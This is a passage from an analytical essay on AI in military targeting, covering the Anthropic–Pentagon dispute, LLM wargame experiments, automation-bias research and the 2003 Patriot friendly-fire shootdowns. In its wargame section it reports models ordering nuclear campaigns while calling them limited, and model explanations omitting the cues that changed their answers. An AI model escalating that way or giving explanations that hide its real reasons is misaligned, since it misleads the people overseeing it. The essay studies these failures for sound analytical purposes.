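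When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In August 2026 the California court found that Anthropic cannot do this once it has delivered a model, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views.

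In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. By then the Pentagon was already preparing to move its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A group of former officials supported the request in a brief, according to a later article by Vincent (2026).

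The dispute provides limited evidence about reliability. Anthropic knows its own model's failures better than outsiders do, but Amodei's statement includes no test results, and a company that sells itself on safety has reasons to sound cautious. His comparison with highly trained professionals also relies on the flattering picture of soldiers that Heller objects to. However, the California court listed as undisputed that language models can make mistaken judgements and that the risk grows when they act with little human supervision. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models, and if so, changing supplier doesn't answer Amodei's objection.

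The appeals court is also worried about safety, but for different people. A model that refuses to continue an attack might save a family or leave a platoon without support.

According to the California order, the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, partly by comparing its answers with human ones. Results from such tests on decisions about force would be far more useful than either side's statements.

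### Whether broader competence would cure brittleness

There are good reasons to expect general models to fix some of the failures of narrow ones. A model that has learned about farming, surrender and scrap metal might work out what it is looking at even if the object isn't on a detector's list. In Chupilkin's experiment, high civilian casualties made the models less willing to go to war even without the added sentence. The large differences between models in Drinkall's simulations suggest that developers can influence this kind of behaviour.

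But the effect of one added sentence is also a form of brittleness, caused by wording rather than weather. It may be harder to test for, because a situation can be phrased in far more ways than there are kinds of weather.

General models can also make mistakes and justify them persuasively. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 ordered a wide nuclear campaign on the last turn and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation's random accidents then turned it into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude noted that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and, in the same turn, escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike. In both cases the reasoning sounds careful but the choice is extreme, whereas a detector's wrong label comes without an argument for it. Chupilkin also cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out the cues that had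 changed their answers, so reading a model's reasons may not reveal its mistake.

A general model may also pursue its task further than people would want. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns of sub-goals that serve a system's objective but conflict with human values. The nuclear campaign in Payne's 2026 games looks like an example.

These failures matter less if the model can only stop attacks. Suppose a narrow detector finds a tank, a person approves the strike, and a general model checks the video for children or a white flag. If the model wrongly stops the strike, the army loses a chance to hit a tank, but the model can't start a wrong strike. The benefit would shrink if the person began to approve doubtful targets because they expected the model to catch mistakes. Commanders would also have to accept a weapon that sometimes doesn't fire after a person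 has approved the strike, which is close to the appeals court's concern.

### What written dilemmas leave out

Whoever writes a dilemma has already identified what is in the scene and picked out the details that matter. The text can state that a site is a refugee camp, for example, when a drone's footage might not make that clear. With the armed man at the market, much of the difficulty lies in noticing the two children and in not knowing whether he is a fighter. A model could give an excellent answer to a written description of him and still fail to notice the children on video.

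Proportionality also depends on amounts. Chupilkin points out that labels such as "high" can't show how models respond to the number of casualties, so we can't learn from his experiment whether a model would accept one death or thirty for the same military gain. These experiments also don't include an enemy who studies the model and feeds it false information. Diller and colleagues admit that even their detailed simulation can't measure a machine's physical resilience to an enemy's manipulation or the reliability of its kill switch.

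Some of the conditions missing from these tests might favour the machine. An officer answering a questionnaire in an office is rested and safe, and may choose much worse under fire. The tests could therefore make people look better than they would be in combat, where Lamparth's finding that experts were less aggressive may not hold.

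## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Armies usually answer doubts about recognition software by putting a person in charge of it. If the software labels a tin-roofed shed as a tank, an operator is supposed to notice before the munition dives. Psychologists have tested this kind of arrangement for decades and found that people often miss machine errors they could have caught. How often they miss them depends heavily on the task and on what else they are doing. Very little of the evidence comes from soldiers choosing targets.

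### How supervision fails

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of it. An operator who approves a strike on a shed because the software labeled it a tank, without checking the label, makes an error of commission. An operator who misses a real tank because they relied on the software to mark it, instead of looking for themselves, makes an error of omission.

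Loss of vigilance is more a matter of where operators direct their attention than of complacency, as researchers often call it. An operator with several video feeds and a radio to answer will look least often at the feed that never causes trouble, which is sensible until the software on that feed fails. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed his exits while busy with emails and calls. Within weeks another Tesla driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Both men had their own lives at stake, so fear of the consequences evidently isn't enough to keep people watching.

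Even after noticing a problem, an operator who has been watching rather than acting may need time to work out what the munition is doing and where friendly troops are before deciding whether to abort. If that takes twenty seconds and the munition will hit in ten, the operator can't abort in time. Giving the operator part of the job seems to help. In the simulated attacks in *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the weapon release to them than when the computer did everything.

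### Whether better automation makes people less watchful

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at detecting the system's failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well whether or not its reliability was constant.

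This experiment compared steady reliability with fluctuating reliability, not a good machine with a better one. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2016) reported a similar result: people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation that alternated between high and low accuracy (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* mentions research showing that trust can also carry over between machines. Drivers who started with a more capable automated system brought that trust to other systems that might be less capable. An operator who moves from a good targeting system to a mediocre one may do the same.

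A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over after a breakdown. The harm to takeovers was less consistent, appearing in five of the nine experiments that tested for it. It was strongest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In a weapon, that is the step from drawing a box around a tank to recommending an attack on it.

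Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such laboratory results can predict how people perform in complex real work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from laboratory data, so researchers should study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from them. If they are right, this doubt applies to reassuring laboratory results as much as to alarming ones.

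Some of the largest effects come from medicine. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI assistant that researchers had set up to be wrong on some scans. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists fell from around 80% to about 22%, and the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell to 45%.

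When an automated system is wrong, people can also perform worse with its help than without it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games. On the cases that the AI misjudged, people working alone were right 32.2% of the time, while people with the AI's help were right 20.3% of the time.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

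Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten more rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look and parts of the aircraft were obscured.

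In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, was thoroughly tested or still in training, and gave right or wrong advice.

Horowitz and Kahn also gave each participant a score for AI background that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds in armies, the riskiest supervisors are people who have come to like AI through using it but don't yet know its limits.

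The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it includes changes towards both right and wrong advice. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The fall at the top of the scale depends on relatively few people, because about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on an index whose highest score was 0.86.

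Another of their results bears more directly on judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The experiment measured how readily people defer to an unfamiliar machine, but ten rounds are too few for anyone's attention to drift, so it didn't measure what happens after a month of watching a machine that is nearly always right.

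### Cadets and strike decisions

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, AI background and practice scores. The cadets' figure comes from only about 20 mistakes.

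Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, when most people had much less experience with AI. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage.

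The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The advice was no better in those rounds, because the experimenters had made it right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues see the change as well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond reasonably to what they were told. But an officer who hears that a recognition program passed its tests in the desert may also trust it more in the snow.

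People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues attribute the Vincennes disaster partly to this. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner, but the crew rejected that identification. They report that cadets in the experiment rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, and civilians in 45.1%.

Those figures are probably too high. By design, 236 cadets would have received AI advice in about 524 of the easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516. It seems to include almost every such round, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it counts as having rejected correct advice. The rates for following wrong advice would also be too low, because a cadet whose first answer was already wrong couldn't be misled into changing it.

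In an experiment that the Carnegie Endowment described in May 2026, people were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though they warn that this is a single study with clear limitations.

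However, a person can be suspicious of AI in general and reluctant to approve a strike, yet still fail to notice that a particular target is wrong. Extra detail could also be harmful if it comes from the same faulty sensor reading as the label.

### How far vigilance would have to fall

A simple model shows when a better machine with a less watchful supervisor does worse than the pair it replaced:

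residual error = machine error × share of errors the person fails to catch

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Machine error | Share the person catches | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |

Suppose a machine's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, and the person supervising it has been catching 80% of its errors. If the person stays just as watchful, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 1% to 0.4%. If the person starts catching only 30%, it rises to 1.4%. The person must catch more than 50% for the better machine to reduce uncaught errors. This is because the machine makes errors 2.5 times less often, so the total falls only if the share the person misses grows by less than 2.5 times.

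This worry applies only until the machine's own error rate falls below 1%. Below that, as the last row of the table shows, the machine does better than the original pair even if nobody is watching. The danger therefore lies in a middle range, where the machine is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still makes too many errors to be left unchecked. However, a machine that is wrong 0.5% of the time in the desert might be wrong 20% of the time in the snow, and by then its operators may have lost the habit of checking.

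The experiments make a catch rate of 30% believable, since the less experienced radiologists did worse than that when the AI misled them. But they don't show that the rate would fall from 80% to 30% because a machine improved, and none of them compared a machine that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time. The 1993 experiment supports the direction of the change, at least for people with other tasks to do. The cadets, who did only one task, for ten rounds, followed wrong advice far less often than the 70% required in the model. So a fall that large is plausible for a busy operator on a long shift, but nobody has shown it in targeting.

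The catch rate can also fall even if operators stay just as watchful, because engineers will probably fix the obvious errors first, such as the sheds. The remaining errors may be ones that fool people too, such as a friendly tank half hidden by trees.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Training and knowledge.** *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that automation bias affects experts and teams as well as novices. The West Point results are more hopeful, as are those of the game testers. Wrong AI judgements reduced the testers' accuracy, but they recovered about 60% of the loss when the experimenters also gave them relevant knowledge.

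Experience on the job protects less consistently. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* notes that the least experienced of the radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI, whereas in a 1998 experiment, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

The 1993 results suggest that letting trainees experience the machine's failures, and not just telling them that it can fail, might help, since people whose automation varied in reliability stayed more alert. However, none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used this kind of training, so they don't show how much it would help when a highly automated system breaks down.

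*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. A confidence score may therefore be as useful as an explanation, and quicker to read, if the target detector is well calibrated.

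**Forced delay.** Some designs make people stop and think before they can accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), found that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI. The aircraft experiments included one, since participants recorded their own answer before they saw the advice. This may partly explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice so well. An operator who sees the box and the word "tank" first has no chance to form an independent opinion.

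An army could copy that design by showing the operator the plain image first and the software's label a few seconds later. The delay would matter little in an attack on a parked truck, but a crew facing an incoming missile doesn't have time to wait.

Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent warnings and to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into the update. Drivers could ignore some of the new safety features.

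### From volunteers to crews under fire

Volunteers in a laboratory have less training than a military crew and nothing at stake, so they may be more careless. But most experiments are short, and the automation in them makes many errors. In the aircraft experiments about half the advice was wrong, whereas an operator in the field might see one false target in a shift, or in a month. The experiments are therefore probably poor at detecting the slow loss of vigilance that matters most when a weapon is reliable.

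The West Point analysis also used only rounds in which a careful person could check the answer against the picture. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a worse situation, in which the system filters out the alternatives and shows a commander a single "best" target, so even an alert commander has nothing to compare it with. An operator who has to approve AI-proposed targets quickly also can't check them properly, because there isn't enough time.

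Military institutions put pressures on commanders that volunteers in experiments do not face. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that a commander who overrules the AI and is wrong may look negligent, while one who follows it can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. Following the AI can therefore be safer for a commander's career, even when the commander doubts it. Organisational habits matter too. Horowitz and Kahn note that the Patriot crews of 2003 worked in an organisation that defaulted to the automated settings.

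Researchers have begun to make the task more realistic. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. The Australian Army Research Centre followed a pilot study of AI-supported battlefield decisions with a more tightly controlled experiment. Armies could also measure vigilance directly by inserting known false targets into ordinary training shifts over several months and counting how many operators approve.

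## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People have also followed a machine's wrong advice in war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews supervising the highly automated Patriot air defence system acted on two false reports of incoming missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. British and American investigators studied both shootdowns, and enough of their work is public to follow the events almost step by step.

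### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which the crew controls them. Software joins successive radar echoes into a "track", a record of one object's path, and labels the track as an aircraft or a type of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the battery needs an operator's authorisation to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

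John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a missile defence system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, started working on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the designers had adapted Patriot's firing logic from Safeguard. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer controlled most of the battle.

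Hawley thinks an all-or-nothing mode made sense for Safeguard, which would have fired at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war. Few other objects would have been there to confuse it, and a mistaken shot would have mattered little compared with a warhead getting through. Patriot works lower down, in air crowded with other traffic, but it inherited the same mode, which gave operators few chances to influence the software.

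Hawley took part in early studies that found the automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Afterward, the Army was convinced that the mode worked.

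The evidence for that confidence was poor. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a 2004 NBC News report, states that the military and the manufacturer claimed a success rate of up to 80%, but congressional auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted at most four of 47 Scuds. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war.

### The Tornado

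Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down one of two British Tornado jets returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reports that as the jet began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query to the aircraft and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their rules allowed them to do so in self-defence.

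Several safeguards might have prevented this. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. McCarthy's 2013 MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, explains that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand if their battalion headquarters had told them to.

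A reply from the Tornado's IFF transponder would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Ground staff had tested the transponder before take-off, and the navigator checked its switches at the proper times. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew couldn't follow them without knowing that theirs had failed.

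The battery was also relying on only one type of IFF code, the encrypted Mode 4, because nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, and McCarthy calls Mode 1 a double-check. But Mode 1 would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in it, and a power failure may well have disabled both modes on the aircraft.

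The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they received no data from other radars. The inquiry thought that with more information they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. McCarthy adds that the radio relay was too slow for them to check with headquarters in the time they had.

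The inquiry calls this arrangement "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its usual links to headquarters, not that the machine decided to fire. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile.

FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and belonged to a unit that had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The British inquiry considered them fully trained, but for the wrong task. Their training had used generic threats and paid little attention to Iraqi weapons or false alarms. The Army had also taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

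Accounts differ on how long the crew could have waited before firing. The British inquiry gives about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, which would have left almost no time to question the label. The inquiry's figure seems more reliable because its members had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. However, Hawley had read the American inquiry documents and may have been counting only the last stage of the decision.

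The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, but it listed both those rules and the transponder among eight contributory factors.

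### An American jet fires on a Patriot

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot responded by firing an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody.

The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, so the pilot may have been right about the danger and wrong only about whose radar it was. The pilot, not software, picked the target, after a correct warning and with very little time.

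### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. Hawley explains that units left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers in standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This was a makeshift safeguard, and it didn't change what the software would do once a launcher was ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 over the Karbala area of central Iraq, on his way back to his aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official account of what followed. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre that coordinated the batteries, and the centre marked the object as a missile. Seconds later a battery closer to the front also detected a missile, and its crew decided that they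 and the troops they were defending were the target. Each report made the others involved more confident that a missile was coming.

In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. White radioed that he could see two missiles. He tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft within seconds and killed him.

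The official account is less clear about what the director intended. The NBC News report quotes it as saying that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", violating proper procedures. Staff who were so sure they faced a missile might have fired a moment later anyway.

It is also uncertain what the radars had detected. According to the Defense Science Board, the system classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. Hawley wrote much the same in 2007, but in 2017 he attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, not to the F/A-18. In this later account, the interceptor flew towards a missile that didn't exist, switched on its seeker as it got close, and detected White's jet.

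The Board's account implies that the software mislabelled a real object, while Hawley's implies that it reported one that wasn't there. If Hawley is right, a better method of telling jets from missiles wouldn't have helped.

Some other evidence favours Hawley's version. The Washington Post points out that the official summary never explains how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which is less puzzling if the track wasn't the jet. Patriot radars had also produced false tracks elsewhere. CBS-11, a Dallas television station, reported on an Army briefing that described false missile tracks at a battery in Jordan before the invasion. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery and described operators seeing "spurious targets" labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. Interference might also explain why two batteries agreed, if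 it affected both radars. But Hawley gives no radar data, and the Board's full report is classified, so the question remains open.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board's task force identified three main weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews were trained to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

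In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study what he saw as a lack of vigilance among crews and an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team at the laboratory spent months reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train, and looked at how the problem had built up over the years.

Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks. Developers hadn't fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training didn't cover it. The Army had assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but no test had checked whether they could.

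After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience. Its inquiry into the shootdowns criticised the training as "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation. Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, since the crews did what the Army had taught them. He also criticises his own profession. Human-factors specialists had been assessing Patriot for 20 years, and in his view they had missed "the elephants in the middle of the room".

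Hawley had a personal stake in this explanation, because he had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about automation and training, and the British inquiry criticised the same habit of firing early and trusting the system.

Patriot's record against missiles was much better. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units didn't fire at six others because of where they were expected to land. The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, didn't break up in flight, so they weren't the hardest targets Patriot could face. Still, a single hit on a crowded camp could have killed many more people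 than the two shootdowns did, and a fully manual system would probably have been too slow to prevent one.

### The "dangerous middle ground"

Hawley explains the shootdowns with an idea from research on automation. A system is in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation when it does most of the work but still needs a person at critical moments. Its operators lose practice and vigilance, and then have to take over when something unusual happens. Vane described the job as a day of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Hawley argues that a supervised system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

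If this explains the shootdowns, better software, better crews or a different operating mode should have prevented them. Nobody can test that directly, but the published accounts support some reasonable guesses.

| Change | The Tornado | The F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter classification criteria | Probably prevents it | Helps only if the software mislabelled the jet itself |
| Filtering of false tracks | No effect | Prevents it if the track came from interference |
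| Working IFF on the aircraft | Prevents it | Doubtful if the track came from interference |
| Crews trained to question the software | May prevent it | May prevent it |
| Operator consent before every launch | Probably no effect, since the crew chose to fire | Prevents the accidental launch, but perhaps not a deliberate one |
| Full data links | Probably helps | Helps only if they bring in other kinds of evidence |

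Classification criteria matched to Iraqi weapons would probably have excluded a descending Tornado. They would also have made the software more likely to miss an anti-radiation missile that nobody knew Iraq had, which is the usual trade-off between false alarms and missed targets. Whether better classification would have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown depends on whether the radar was tracking the jet or a target that didn't exist.

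A crew that had practised on false alarms might have waited those extra seconds for the Tornado's path to change. Waiting would have been hard, because the crew believed the Tornado was a missile coming for them. Arkin's argument that a robot needn't shoot first has some force here, since an army could order an uncrewed battery to wait and accept losing it. But this battery was also protecting troops, who would have lost their defence against ballistic missiles if it were destroyed.

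At the command centre, a better-trained director would have known what "ready" meant in automatic mode. But this would have saved White only if somebody had used the extra time to doubt the track. Few people would have doubted it when two batteries were reporting the same missile. The batteries were in contact with each other in this case, which helped to spread the mistake. A link to a different kind of sensor, or to somebody who knew where the Navy's jets were, would have been more useful than a second Patriot radar.

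Hawley traces both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The British summary doesn't specify which mode the battery was in when it shot down the Tornado, but it describes people who saw a symbol, considered it for up to a minute and fired, so requiring their consent would not have prevented that loss. Semi-automatic mode would have prevented the missile launch against the F/A-18, which the director apparently didn't intend.

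The idea of a dangerous middle ground therefore fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. White died partly because commanders had added a human check to a mode that wasn't designed for one, and the person using that check misunderstood it. The Tornado's crew died after a person approved a wrong recommendation without having a good way to check it. That could also happen with a much simpler machine, or with a decision-support system that can't fire at all.

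Moving back towards manual control has drawbacks too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, required the batteries to ask permission for each shot, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile would often arrive before they could get an answer. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries made no more mistaken launches, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles for them to stop.

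Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, and that operators who trust the system too little in that situation could get people killed. The right degree of automation depends on what else is in the sky. Patriot's designers, unlike Safeguard's, could not assume that no friendly aircraft would be there.

### What two accidents can establish

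Two accidents in eleven Patriot engagements can't establish an error rate. If the engagements are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the share of mistakes runs from roughly 2% to 52%, and the data come from only one war.

The shootdowns also cannot show that automation made air defence more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. That would require knowing how many friendly aircraft a less automated system would have shot down under the same conditions, and how many Iraqi missiles it would have let through. The F-16 pilot's mistake suggests that a less automated system might also have shot down friendly aircraft.

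Up to 40 American fire units were in the field with the same general doctrine of trusting the system, and nearly all of them avoided shooting down a friendly aircraft. The trust in the software that the inquiries emphasised helps to explain why nobody stopped the two mistakes, but not why they happened on those two nights. More specific causes help to explain that, such as a dead transponder, equipment stuck in transit and an order that meant something different in automatic mode.

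However, two cases are enough to refute the Army's assumption before 2003 that trained operators would catch the software's classification errors. The accidents also show that an army can learn about a fault in testing and go to war without fixing it or properly warning its crews. According to Hawley, an investigator who had read his 1992 paper told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make with a system, not when or how often they will make them.

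### Changes since 2003

Some of the fixes were simple and did not require better target recognition. The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007.

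The US Army replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that with it, operators have to consent explicitly to each engagement. The Army also added more oversight of firing decisions and used cases like those of 2003 to teach trainees how to question the software's classifications. But it didn't lengthen the training much, and its personnel system kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient.

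Later tests showed that the underlying problems remained. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that it had written partly in response to the shootdowns. Hawley's 2007 report describes mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and conditions likely to cause them, as "all-too-frequent" during the test. In 2017 he wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when operators faced situations they hadn't seen before. Mistakes in tests don't kill anyone, and testers deliberately create difficult situations, so these results don't show how often crews would make such mistakes in war.

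Reports from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, partly support him. DOT&E reported that in simulations during 2015, Patriot did not always detect and classify targets properly, and that new software made its IFF worse. The Army then changed the software. In 2017 Patriot hit all five targets in its flight tests, but DOT&E still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements, as it had in three earlier tests. It also repeated a recommendation that the Army test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the condition that caused serious trouble in Iraq.

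By 2018 the Army had finished testing an upgrade meant to improve identification and reduce false tracks. DOT&E found that the upgraded system performed as well as or better than the previous version overall, but the old training problems remained and there were some new problems in how people and equipment worked together. The public reports don't include a rate of mistaken engagements for any of these versions, so it is impossible to tell how much safer Patriot has become for friendly aircraft.

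The Army's newer system for connecting isolated batteries is the Integrated Battle Command System, which networks many radars and launchers. DOT&E classified its 2023 report on the system's operational testing. DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* describes a successful test in October 2025, but hitting a target over a test range is little evidence that the system can recognise friendly jets in a crowded sky. The network should help a crew like the one that shot down the Tornado, but its usefulness in a case like the F/A-18's would depend on how it treats a false track that several radars share.

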